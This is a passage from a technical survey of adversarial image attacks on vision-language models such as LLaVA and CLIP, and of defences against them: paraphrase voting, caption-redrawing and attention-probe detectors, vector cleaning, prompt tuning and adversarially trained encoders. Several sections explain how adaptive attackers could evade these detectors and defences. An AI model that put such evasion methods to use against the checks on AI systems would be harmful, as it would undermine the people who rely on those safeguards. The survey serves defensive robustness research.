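| PDA-RDA | 61.2% | 45.8% | 6.0 |
| PDA-RJV | 65.2% | 49.0% | 10.5 |
| Full PDA | 75.4% | 57.0% | 15.5 |

The accuracies are for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and the times are for the 13-billion-parameter version on ImageNet-D. The last row's accuracies come from the main test, where the undefended scores were two or three points lower. On VQAv2, accuracy rose with the amount of work the helper did. This could be because the helper supplies some answers itself or because it is good at spotting inconsistent ones.

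On ImageNet-D, PDA-PV, the version with the least help, did as well as the full procedure. It replaces the answer options with others that imply the same choice, such as "leg area" and "chest area" for "jeans" and "t shirt". The attack may have made the image resemble jeans without making it look like a picture of legs. If so, the model can choose between the new options using visual evidence that the attack left intact.

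The choice of helper also mattered. With GPT-4.1-mini, one version of PDA left the model Ovis2 at 89.8% on attacked VQAv2 images. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 61.2%, far below the 88.0% that Ovis2 achieved with no defence at all. A weak helper can therefore turn correct answers into wrong ones. (The 88.0% is another sign of a weak attack, at least on that model.)

### Attacks optimised across questions

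The PGD attack in the main test was not adaptive, so Xu and colleagues also optimised images with PDA in place. With $p$ for the sampled paraphrases and $d$ for the sampled decompositions, the attacker's objective was

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{p,d}\big[L\big(f_{\text{PDA}}(x+\delta;\,p,d),\,y\big)\big]$$

They ran versions that averaged over paraphrases, over decompositions and over both. These are the VQAv2 accuracies:

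| Attack optimised for | No defence | PDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 45% | 75% |
| Paraphrases | 41% | 72% |
| Decompositions | 40% | 70% |
| Both | 42% | 74% |

PDA lost no more than five points, but these results again suggest that the attacks were poorly optimised. The adaptive images damaged the undefended model more than images optimised for that model did, and the same happened in all three comparisons on ImageNet-D. An attack that fully uses its budget on one question should raise the loss on that question at least as much as an attack prepared for other questions. Averaging over both sources of variation also worked less well than averaging over either one, although it matches the actual defence most closely. Xu and colleagues don't report the number of attack steps or samples per step, or explain how they handled the helper, whose weights are private.

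An attacker can target PDA without gradients from the helper, because the prompts that produce the atomic questions are public. The attacker can generate many of these questions, record the model's answers on the clean image, and optimise the image to change as many answers as possible. The result would be a question-agnostic perturbation aimed at PDA's own questions.

Whether it would defeat the vote depends on how often the five paraphrases fail together. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no question, each paraphrase independently leads to the right answer with probability $p$. The majority is then right with probability

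$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.7, $P$ is 0.84, so voting helps. If an attack lowers $p$ to 0.4, $P$ is 0.32, and voting makes things worse. If all five paraphrases always succeed or fail together, $P$ equals $p$ and voting has no effect. This could happen in LLaVA, where every atomic question uses the same image vectors. If an attack made the soup's vectors match those of a sandwich, all five paraphrases would get the same wrong answer.

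Xu and colleagues tested three transfer attacks, including AttackVLM and AnyAttack, that alter the image without regard to the user's question. They didn't test an attack of this kind with full access to the model. Under the three attacks, PDA raised VQAv2 accuracy from 77% to 81%, from 75% to 79% and from 79% to 81%. If these tests also used the smaller LLaVA-1.5, PDA recovered roughly a third of the lost accuracy, compared with three-quarters under PGD. This is consistent with splitting the question working best against damage tied to particular questions, but the comparison is only suggestive because all three attacks did little harm.

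### Commercial models

PDA needs only a model's written answers, so it can also be used with commercial services. Xu and colleagues computed attacked images on LLaVA and gave them to three such models:

| Model | VQAv2, no defence → PDA | ImageNet-D, no defence → PDA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% → 90% | 67% → 76% |
| Claude | 82% → 88% | 61% → 70% |
| Gemini | 76% → 86% | 67% → 72% |

Without scores on clean images, these gains can't be attributed to robustness. PDA raised LLaVA's accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images by more than it raised any of these scores. On VQAv2, the helper's instructions also force answers into the short form required by the scoring, with no articles and only a number for questions about quantity. This formatting alone might raise the score of a commercial model that gave correct answers in a longer form.

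## Detecting and repairing attacked images with text

Some defences use text to detect an attack on an image, or to repair the vector that the encoder computes from the image. How well they can work depends on where the text comes from. Independent text, such as a list of class names, a caption that someone supplied, or the user's question, is available before the model processes the image. Derived text is what the model writes after processing the image, such as its own caption, so an attack on the image can falsify it. If an attack makes a model mistake a dog for a cat, the derived caption will be about a cat. PDA uses both kinds of text and leaves the image unchanged. It rewords the question, which is independent, and takes a vote over the model's answers, which are derived.

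Being independent doesn't make text informative, since the words "a photo of a" fit every photograph.

### Redrawing the picture from its caption

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, built a detector that relies entirely on derived text. It has four steps:

1. The model under protection captions the image.
2. An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from the caption.
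3. One or more image encoders turn both pictures into vectors.
4. The detector computes the similarity of the vectors and flags the original image if the result is below a threshold.

With $c$ for the caption, $G$ for the generator and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ for the encoders, the similarity is

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\big(f_k(x),\,f_k(G(c))\big)$$

If the model captions an attacked photograph of a dog as "a cat on a sofa", the generator draws a cat. A second encoder that the attack has not affected still places the photograph near images of other dogs, so the similarity between the photograph and the generated image is low. Detection therefore depends on the second encoder representing the original photograph correctly. The caption only carries the model's error into the generated image, where the comparison can expose it.

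For BLIP-2, one of the encoders gave an average similarity of 0.71 on clean images and 0.44 on images attacked with the transfer version of AttackVLM. The scores overlapped, with some clean images as low as 0.15 and some attacked ones as high as 0.83, so any threshold would misclassify some images. Using five encoders together, MirrorCheck caught 83% to 90% of the attacked images on four models and wrongly flagged 10% to 17% of the clean ones.

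CLIP can compare a caption with an image directly, without generating a picture from the caption, but this was right only 51% to 62% of the time on tests where half the images were clean. Fares and colleagues chose to compare two images instead because models like CLIP handle word order and the positions of objects poorly. Direct comparison is probably also inaccurate because AttackVLM moves the image towards the false caption in CLIP's own vector space, so CLIP scores the two as a match.

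The same problem can affect MirrorCheck. When used alone on the model UniDiffuser, one of the five encoders caught 37% of the attacked images and flagged 64% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. It gave higher similarity scores to the attacked images and their redrawn versions (0.81) than to the clean images and theirs (0.75). The attack had probably been optimised on that encoder.

MirrorCheck's accuracy also varied by model. For MiniGPT-4, it was 66%, while three other detectors reached 85%. MirrorCheck is slow, taking about 15 seconds per image, though using fewer generation steps cut this to 1.2 seconds with a small loss of accuracy.

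### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker needs an image that produces a false caption and also resembles the picture generated from that caption. Gradients can't pass through the caption because words are discrete. Attackers get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the discrete step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. Here the substitute was a small network, trained on 34,000 images, that converts the captioning model's internal features into input for the generator.

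Fares and colleagues tested this attack on a version of MirrorCheck that picks its generator and encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. When the attack had a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, the detector was right about 95% of the time with three encoders at the two lower noise levels, and over 98% of the time with seven or more encoders. However, the test used only ten pairs of images and targets.

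A second adaptive attack, with a different objective, was more successful. When the detector used one encoder and the attacker knew which, detection accuracy was 55%, or 50% with added noise. If half the images were clean, as in the main tests, guessing would also achieve 50%. With five encoders, all known to the attacker, accuracy was 75%, or 85% with noise. Fares and colleagues conclude that detection remains strong even against an attacker who knows every encoder, but these figures support that only for the larger sets of encoders. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests that this test was also very small.

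The attack was less effective when adapted to evade the detector. The similarity between the model's caption and the attacker's chosen caption fell from 0.73 under the ordinary attack to between 0.60 and 0.67 under the adaptive one.

### An irrelevant question as a probe

The detector in *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the model a fixed question unrelated to the image, such as "Is there a clock?", and does not use the answer. It examines the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each image vector contributes as the model generates its first word. InstructBLIP's language model has 32 layers and receives 32 image vectors, so keeping only the largest attention value for each combination of layer and vector gives 1,024 numbers per image.

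To train the detector, Zhang and colleagues attacked 5,000 COCO photographs with PGD at 8/255 and recorded the model's attention patterns for the clean and attacked versions. They fitted a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to separate the two groups. The groups differed so much that a decision tree using only two of the 1,024 numbers in each pattern caught 90% of the attacked images. Checking a new image takes one extra run of the model with the probe question.

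The full detector caught 96.5% of attacked COCO images. It caught 98.5% at a budget of 16/255 but only 38% at 2/255, even though attacks that small can ruin a caption. On images that Dong and colleagues made for their attack on Bard, it caught 98% to 100%, depending on the version of InstructBLIP. This is good evidence that the detector works on attacks computed on other models.

The false-alarm rate was about 1% in most of the COCO tests and 10% on ImageNet. One COCO test also had a rate of 10%, but its results are identical to those for the same attack on ImageNet, which suggests a copying error. Zhang and colleagues attribute that 10% to a mismatch between the attacks used for training and testing, but the kind of attack can't affect false alarms, which occur on clean images. The rate therefore seems to depend on how closely users' pictures resemble the training photographs, which a defender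 can't control.

The probe question holds the text constant so that differences in attention must come from the image, but it gives the model no information about what the image shows. None of the attacks in these tests took the detector into account. An adaptive attacker could add a loss term that keeps the attention pattern for the probe question close to that of the clean image. Keeping the question secret might make this harder, but the attacker could optimise over many possible probe questions, as QAVA does with ordinary ones.

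### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most images that people upload are clean. If a share $p$ of images are attacked, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

With the COCO rates for PIP, $r=0.965$ and $f=0.01$, a service that receives a million images would get these results:

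| Share of images attacked | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96,500 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 965 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 97 | 9,999 | 1% |

When one image in 10,000 is attacked, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false, even though the detector is no worse. At the 10% false-alarm rate on ImageNet, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

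Zhang and colleagues reduced false alarms by asking three probe questions and flagging an image only if all three answers indicated an attack. On ImageNet, this lowered the false alarm rate from 10% to 5.7%, while the share of attacks caught fell from 93.8% to 90.3%. The gain is small because the three questions tend to produce false alarms on the same clean images. If their errors had been independent, each with a 10% rate, all three would have wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean images.

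Such a detector could still help choose which images to send to a slower check. But refusing to answer whenever it flagged an image would turn away thousands of ordinary users for every hundred attackers.

### Which input is wrong

A defender can also detect attacks by comparing a supplied caption with the model's own description of the image. Suppose an online shop lists a "red leather handbag" and the model describes the photograph as a blue rucksack. Someone may have attacked the photograph, the seller may have pasted in the wrong text, or the model may have made an ordinary mistake. The mismatch alone doesn't show which of these happened, and Hua and colleagues' probes had the same limit.

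The mismatch counts against the image only if the defender has a separate reason to trust the text, for example because the shop wrote the listing from its own stock records. But then the model could answer the question about colour from the text alone. Detection is most useful when the user asks about something the trusted text doesn't mention, such as whether the bag has a shoulder strap. The mismatch is then a reason not to accept the model's answer.

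When the text is derived from the image, the image is the only outside input, so a mismatch can't come from a seller's careless description. It can still come from a poor caption or a poor image generated from that caption. MirrorCheck also can't replace a caption it rejects with a correct one.

### Cleaning the image vector

Repair is more ambitious than detection because it has to recover the right output. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, tried to do this for CLIP by changing the image vector before comparing it with the class labels. The method treats an attacked vector as unlikely and moves it towards more typical values, using the text vector of the blank template "a photo of a" as a guide to what is typical.

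The simpler of two versions, CLIPure-Cos, takes ten steps that increase the cosine similarity between the image vector and the template. With $u$ for the image vector scaled to length 1, $\bar t$ for the template's vector and $\eta$ for the step size, each step is

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta\,\nabla_u\cos(u,\bar t)$$

The other version, CLIPure-Diff, estimates how typical a vector is with part of the image generator DALL-E 2, again guided by the blank template.

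Zhang and colleagues explain in a later appendix that a programming error produced CLIPure's high initial scores under attack. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, CLIPure-Cos had scored 72.6% and CLIPure-Diff 65.0%, while undefended CLIP scored zero. CLIPure-Cos also took only 14% longer than ordinary CLIP. Each cleaning step uses a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. The researchers' code didn't compute it, so the attack followed misleading directions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes this kind of failure.

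They then ran Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that lower the model's score for the right label, and so needs no gradients. With a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of CLIPure-Cos on CIFAR-10 fell to between 3% and 4%, about the same as CLIP with no defence. CLIPure-Diff kept an average of about 60% over 13 data sets, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% under BPDA. (The appendix still contains an older table that gives 94.6% under BPDA, which contradicts the correction.)

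The 60% also doesn't show that CLIPure-Diff is more robust than adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues compare it with under 5% for FARE and TeCoA, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, but the test may have loaded ordinary CLIP in their place by mistake. In this comparison, both have exactly the same accuracy on clean images as CLIPure-Cos, which uses ordinary CLIP, on all 13 data sets. Their clean accuracy was much lower in the earlier experiments.

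CLIPure-Cos did nothing useful because its steps overshot the template and then largely cancelled out. The gradient of the cosine similarity is always at right angles to the image vector, and the step size was 30, which is very large for a vector of length 1. Suppose the image vector is 80 degrees from the template. The first step turns it by $\arctan(30\sin 80°)$, or about 88 degrees, which takes it 8 degrees past the template. The second step turns it back by $\arctan(30\sin 8°)$, or about 77 degrees, leaving it 11 degrees from where it began. Because the number of steps is even, the final vector points roughly the way the original did. CLIP therefore stays accurate on clean images, but the attacker's changes remain in attacked ones.

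A smaller step size would stop the swinging, but the template "A photo of a" would still not contain the correct class, so it would pull the image vectors of a dog and a cat in the same direction. A successful repair would need either correct information remaining in the image vector or a good model of what real image vectors look like.

### Adjusting the prompt for each image

Test-time prompt tuning changes the text vectors that CLIP compares with the image vector, which stays the same. The prompt for each class is the class name with some surrounding words, usually "a photo of a". The method replaces those surrounding words with adjustable vectors and tunes them for every new image. *TAPT* (2024) introduced a version that is designed for attacked images and needs no labelled examples from the task.

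This text is only partly independent of the attacked image, because the class names stay fixed but the tuned vectors are derived from the image. Ideally, tuning would bring the correct label closer to the image vector, but the defender doesn't know which label is correct, so the method needs another objective.

The usual one starts from several altered copies, or views, of the image, such as random crops. If $p_i$ is the set of class probabilities for view $i$ and $\bar p$ is their average over $N$ views, ordinary prompt tuning minimises the entropy of $\bar p$. That entropy has two parts:

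$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}H(p_i)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i\,\|\,\bar p\big)$$

The first part is the average uncertainty of the individual views. The second measures how much the views disagree, using the KL divergence between each view's probabilities and the average. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the first part, because the second causes conflicts when the image is attacked.

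Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 for one view of an image, and the reverse for a second view in which the perturbation still works. The average is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33, and disagreement between them accounts for the remaining 0.37 (figures are rounded). Ordinary tuning would push the two predictions to agree, possibly on "cat". R-TPT makes the prediction for each view more confident separately, then combines them, giving more weight to views with higher estimated reliability.

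A targeted attack can also lower the entropy, so R-TPT needs some views in which cropping has disrupted the perturbation, and a way to recognise them. It can't use the text to do this, because the class names don't make any one answer more likely than another.

For comparison, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses no text to alter the image. It adds a second perturbation, a counterattack, that pushes the image away from its current position in CLIP's vector space. CLIP uses the class names only afterwards, to label the result. *ATAC* (2025) points out that moving away from the attacked position does not necessarily move the image towards the correct one. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares both approaches with test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), which combines CLIP's predictions over altered copies of the image without tuning the prompt. The table gives accuracy on clean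 images, then on attacked ones.

| Defence | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% → 0.6% | 93.4% → 1.1% |
| Counterattack | 54.7% → 35.8% | 94.1% → 18.4% |
| TTE | 71.5% → 32.4% | 92.3% → 47.0% |
| R-TPT | 71.2% → 60.0% | 90.2% → 82.1% |

R-TPT did much better than the other two under attack. Its lead over TTE suggests that altered copies alone don't explain the result. But R-TPT adds both prompt tuning and the weighting of reliable views, and these figures don't separate their effects, so the tuned text may have contributed little.

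The scores also depend on the task and the attack budget. In *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026), a newer prompt-tuning method using a small version of CLIP averaged 40.3% under attack on ImageNet and eight datasets with finer categories. R-TPT scored 5 points lower, at about 35%. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that earlier test-time defences lose accuracy sharply as attacks grow stronger. TTE's accuracy, for example, was below 10% at 4/255 and near zero at 16/255.

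An adaptive attack on prompt tuning would have to optimise the image through the tuning, which again means computing gradients of gradients. The error that made CLIPure look robust could easily recur here, so a high score is weak evidence of robustness without a check such as Square Attack or BPDA. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) also warns that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to bypass them.

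## Robust vision encoders compared with multimodal adversarial training

Defences that leave a model's weights alone have to work with an encoder that small pixel changes easily mislead. A developer who controls training can try to remove that weakness instead. Adversarial training, the standard method, attacks each training image and then trains the model to give the right output anyway. If it makes the vision encoder robust, further training with text may or may not add anything. "Multimodal training" can mean four different things here, and papers often run them together:

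- ordinary training on image-text pairs, as for CLIP
- adversarial training of the encoder, with text as the target that the attacked image must match
- normal training of a language model on the output of a robust encoder
- adversarial training of the whole model, which must answer a clean question correctly from an attacked image

Ordinary training on image-text pairs gives no robustness by itself. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy fell to zero on all 15 image-classification datasets they tested with adversarial perturbations of 4/255. Attaching an ordinary language model doesn't help either, as the white-box attacks on LLaVA showed.

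### Brief adversarial training on ImageNet

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced TeCoA in 2023. It starts from CLIP's trained vision encoder $f$ and continues training it on attacked ImageNet photographs, with the class names as text targets. Apart from a scaling constant, the objective is

$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{s(x+\delta,\,t_y)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x+\delta,\,t_j)}}\right]$$

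where $t_y$ is the correct class name and $s$ is the cosine similarity. The attack inside the brackets pushes the photograph away from its label, and the training pulls it back.

FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no text at all. If $f_0$ is CLIP's original encoder, FARE trains the new one with

$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\lVert f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

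Training pushes the new encoder's output toward the vector that CLIP originally gave the clean photograph. The vectors keep nearly the same meaning as before, so a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model. Sim-CLIP (2024) also trains without labels and keeps the new vectors close to CLIP's.

Staying close to CLIP can force a robust encoder to try to reproduce features that an attacker can erase. Suppose one number in CLIP's vector depends on the fine texture of fur, and is 0.8 for one photograph and 0.2 for another. If an attacker can erase the texture within the perturbation budget, the encoder can't use it to tell the attacked photographs apart. The best single output for both is then 0.5, which is off by 0.3 for each. An encoder that didn't have to reproduce CLIP's vector could use that number for something the attacker can't erase, such as the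 animal's outline.

Malik and colleagues attribute the limited robustness of FARE and Sim-CLIP to this constraint, but it is probably only part of the reason. TeCoA has no term that keeps it near CLIP's image vectors, yet LLaVA was no more robust with TeCoA than with FARE in tests by Wang and colleagues. At 4/255, LLaVA's COCO caption score was lower with TeCoA than with FARE (41.1 against 52.8), and its VQAv2 accuracy was about the same (31.3% against 30.5%). The small amount of adversarial training may matter as much, because both encoders learn from ImageNet and FARE trains for only two passes through it.

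### Adversarial training on web images

The AdvXL encoders (2024) receive far more adversarial training. They train first on attacked web images, with vectors from CLIP's frozen text encoder as targets, and then on attacked ImageNet photographs. AdvXL-H has 632 million parameters and AdvXL-G has about a billion, while the CLIP encoder in LLaVA has 304 million. AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H skip the ImageNet stage and are the same sizes as LLaVA's CLIP encoder and AdvXL-H, respectively.

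Wang and colleagues trained their own encoder, ΔCLIP, with a loss of the same form as TeCoA's, but they used captions in place of class names and added a second term that trains the encoder to match each caption to its own image among the others in the batch. They also added a captioning loss and mixed the original web captions equally with synthetic ones. To limit computation, they trained the encoder first on 5.12 billion samples with images 112 pixels wide, then on 512 million at 224 pixels and 128 million at 336.

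At 4/255, ΔCLIP labelled 60.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. The gap was much larger on a set of car models, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0%, TeCoA 8.5% and FARE 12.7%. ImageNet-trained encoders evidently gained little robustness on distinctions not covered in that training. On satellite photographs, however, ΔCLIP did worse than FARE, scoring 5.0% against 11.1%.

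### A test for choosing an encoder

Training LLaVA on every available robust encoder would be expensive, so Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, devised a cheaper test, which Malik and colleagues developed further in 2026. It has three steps:

1. Run ImageNet photographs through the robust encoder $\phi_r$ and through CLIP's encoder $\phi_c$.
2. Train a single matrix $W$ that converts the first set of vectors into the second.
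3. Use the converted vectors to classify images by their similarity to CLIP's text vectors, while PGD attacks each image with a budget of 1/255.

One version of the loss for the second step is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert \phi_c(x_i)-W\phi_r(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

where $B$ is the number of photographs in a batch. The 2026 study also gives a version based on cosine similarity. Neither encoder changes during the test, so a good result means that the robust encoder already represents roughly what CLIP represents, in a form that a linear conversion can reach.

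On six datasets, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G kept between 40% and 85% accuracy under attack. Smaller encoders with adversarial training on ImageNet alone stayed below 60% accuracy on every dataset. The large encoders also did better inside LLaVA, as these results predicted.

The prediction was fairly easy, because only one of the small encoders was later compared in LLaVA. The published test also omits AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, which performed best, so it doesn't show whether the method can rank good encoders against each other. The AdvXL encoders were trained against CLIP's text vectors, which gives them an advantage in a test of compatibility with CLIP.

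### Robust encoders inside LLaVA

*Robust-LLaVA* connected AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G to the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna and trained LLaVA normally, without attacks. It evaluated the models with an ensemble of APGD attacks like the one in *Robust CLIP*. At 4/255, the AdvXL-G version scored 76.6 on COCO captions, compared with 35.1 for FARE, and 49.3% on VQAv2, compared with 28.9%. At 8/255, it scored 47.1 on COCO, compared with 18.0 for FARE, and 34.5% on VQAv2, compared with 22.0%.

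These gains came with worse performance on clean images. With AdvXL-G, the COCO score fell from the ordinary model's 126.5 to 110.4, and accuracy on TextVQA's questions about text in images fell from 44.1% to 24.3%.

Malik and colleagues (2026) largely removed that drawback by using the encoders without the ImageNet stage. The table shows average scores across two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The scores at 4/255 come from a single APGD run, and those at 8/255 come from the ensemble attack.

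| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Questions, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 26.1% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 35.2% | 22.4% |
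| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 43.0% | 25.9% |

Malik and colleagues report average gains of 28 CIDEr points and 11.7% over plug-in encoders. These are the differences between AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE at 8/255, so the 11.7% means percentage points. On clean images, AdvXLCLIP-L lost 4.2 CIDEr points and 2.7 points of accuracy compared with CLIP, while FARE lost 12.8 and 6.0. But on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind photographers, AdvXLCLIP-L scored slightly lower than FARE under the ensemble attack (23.0% compared with 23.9%).

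A robust model still performs far worse under an 8/255 attack than on clean images. AdvXLCLIP-L's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 72.4% to 37.6%, and LLaVA could plausibly get about that many answers right by guessing from the questions alone.

The gains seem to come mainly from the new encoder rather than from normal training of the language model on it. In a further comparison, LLaVA went through full end-to-end training with each encoder, including FARE. Under a single APGD attack at 4/255, its COCO score was 61.1 with FARE and 93.2 with AdvXL-G. The language model had the same chance to adapt to both encoders, so its training can't explain most of the difference.

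Two other results show that the weakness is in the encoder. Images attacked on the version of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP lowered that version's COCO score to 3.0 at 4/255, but the versions with FARE and AdvXL-G still scored 117.4 and 110.3 on them, almost the same as on clean images. All three versions use the same language model, but sharing it hardly helped the attack transfer. Adding a robust encoder also does little good if the model keeps a fragile one. When Malik and colleagues gave one model both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP, it scored 18.1 under a white-box attack on the whole model, compared with 93.2 for AdvXL-G alone.

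### What the encoder comparisons separate

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on image-text pairs is the critical factor, and that scale without text is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is the poor result of ViT-B/16. But that encoder is small and was trained only on ImageNet, so it lacks both scale and text. Separating their effects would require an encoder adversarially trained on web images without captions, which the study doesn't include.

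This table gives scores under the ensemble attack at 8/255 for comparisons that change fewer things at once. The comparison of FARE with TeCoA comes from Wang and colleagues, whose FARE scores differ from those of Malik and colleagues, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| What differs | Encoders | COCO captions | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several things at once | FARE → AdvXLCLIP-L | 17.9 → 53.1 | 5.7% → 16.4% |
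| Mainly size | AdvXLCLIP-L → AdvXLCLIP-H | 53.1 → 57.2 | 16.4% → 17.8% |
| Later training on ImageNet | AdvXLCLIP-H → AdvXL-H | 57.2 → 43.9 | 17.8% → 8.1% |
| Text targets in brief training | FARE → TeCoA | 30.4 → 25.0 | 4.2% → 5.1% |

AdvXLCLIP-L did far better than FARE's encoder, which is the same size, and doubling the size added only about four CIDEr points. Size is therefore not the main explanation for the performance gap.

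The ImageNet stage made the encoder worse for LLaVA. It trains the encoder to distinguish 1,000 classes, which a network can do without retaining the letters on a sign or the relations between objects. On clean TextVQA images, accuracy was 42.3% with AdvXLCLIP-H and 21.0% with AdvXL-H. Captions describe more of a picture than class names do, so training on them encourages the encoder to retain more detail. This result supports Malik and colleagues' view that text matters, but the two encoders were trained on different images as well as different text.

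Comparing TeCoA with FARE comes closest to isolating the effect of text as a training target. Both start from the same CLIP encoder and use the same photographs, but only TeCoA matches the photographs to class names. The text brought no consistent benefit, but class names are very limited text, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from full captions.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

Once LLaVA has a robust encoder, a developer can also train the rest of the model on attacked images. For an image $x$, a clean instruction $t$ and the correct answer $a$, the objective is

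$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,t,a)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\sum_i\log p_\theta(a_i\mid x+\delta,\,t,\,a_{<i})\right]$$

The attack inside the brackets changes only the image. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make each correct token probable given the attacked image and the clean instruction, the same inputs the model receives in an image-only attack. This training should therefore teach the language model to use clean text against a corrupted image, if it can learn to do so.

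Malik and colleagues ran it with AdvXLCLIP-L during instruction tuning, the second stage of LLaVA's training, using three PGD steps at 4/255. They kept the encoder frozen and updated only the projector and the language model. Comparing this model with the normally trained one therefore isolates what the language side can learn. These are the scores under the ensemble attack at 8/255:

| Test | Normal training | Adversarial training |
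|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| Flickr30k captions | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| VQAv2 | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| OKVQA | 26.6% | 31.4% |
| VizWiz | 23.0% | 28.2% |
| TextVQA | 16.4% | 18.4% |

Adversarial training produced average gains of 1.9 CIDEr points on captions and 4.3 points of accuracy on questions, far smaller than the gains from replacing FARE with AdvXLCLIP-L. The caption gain is not much larger than the effect of minor training choices, since using five PGD steps instead of three lowered the average caption score by 0.8. Under a single APGD run at 4/255, adversarial training changed the caption score from 81.5 to 81.2 and left question accuracy at 43.0%. It also lowered clean accuracy on questions by 2.4 points and clean caption scores by 4.0 CIDEr points by the study's averages, or 7.3 by its separate scores for the two sets.

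The larger gain on questions suggests that the language model learned to rely more on the clean question, since it cannot rely on a captioning instruction in the same way. If so, the training improved protection only in the weaker sense, by bringing answers back towards the text-only baseline. The TextVQA result is some evidence against this, because accuracy rose by two points even though the answers are words in the picture and are hard to guess. Testing both versions of LLaVA without images would help settle this.

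Wang and colleagues found a larger effect with ΔCLIP. They trained one version of LLaVA normally and two adversarially, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then on images attacked at 4/255 and 8/255.

| Training of LLaVA | COCO captions | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120.1 → 100.1 → 76.4 | 74.8% → 59.6% → 41.1% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 116.6 → 104.4 → 79.8 | 73.8% → 64.9% → 43.9% |
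| Adversarial, 8/255 | 108.6 → 95.4 → 81.3 | 69.5% → 61.0% → 52.4% |

Training at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under the strongest attack by 11.3 points, to 52.4%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.3 points. Guessing alone would not plausibly reach 52.4%, so some of the gain probably reflects better use of the image. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the language model, because Wang and colleagues also trained the encoder, at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest.

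The two studies had different results when they updated the encoder. When Malik and colleagues did so during adversarial instruction tuning, the average caption score under the ensemble attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 from normal training. Updating the encoder too quickly might damage what it learned in its much longer adversarial training. Wang and colleagues updated it more slowly, which could explain why their models improved, but neither group tested this directly.

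Adversarial training of the whole model also helped against attacks meant to make it output a specific sentence. The test used ten photographs for each of six sentences, with a budget of 16/255, which leaves visible marks. The attack succeeded in two of 60 cases (3.3%) against Wang and colleagues' most robust model, compared with 65.0% for FARE and 26.7% for TeCoA. Some of the attacked images contained recognisable pieces of the target sentence, although the attack wasn't designed to produce readable text. When an encoder resists subtle changes, an attacker may therefore have to resort to a typographic attack, which pixel-level adversarial training doesn't address.

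### Why the training fails on an ordinary encoder

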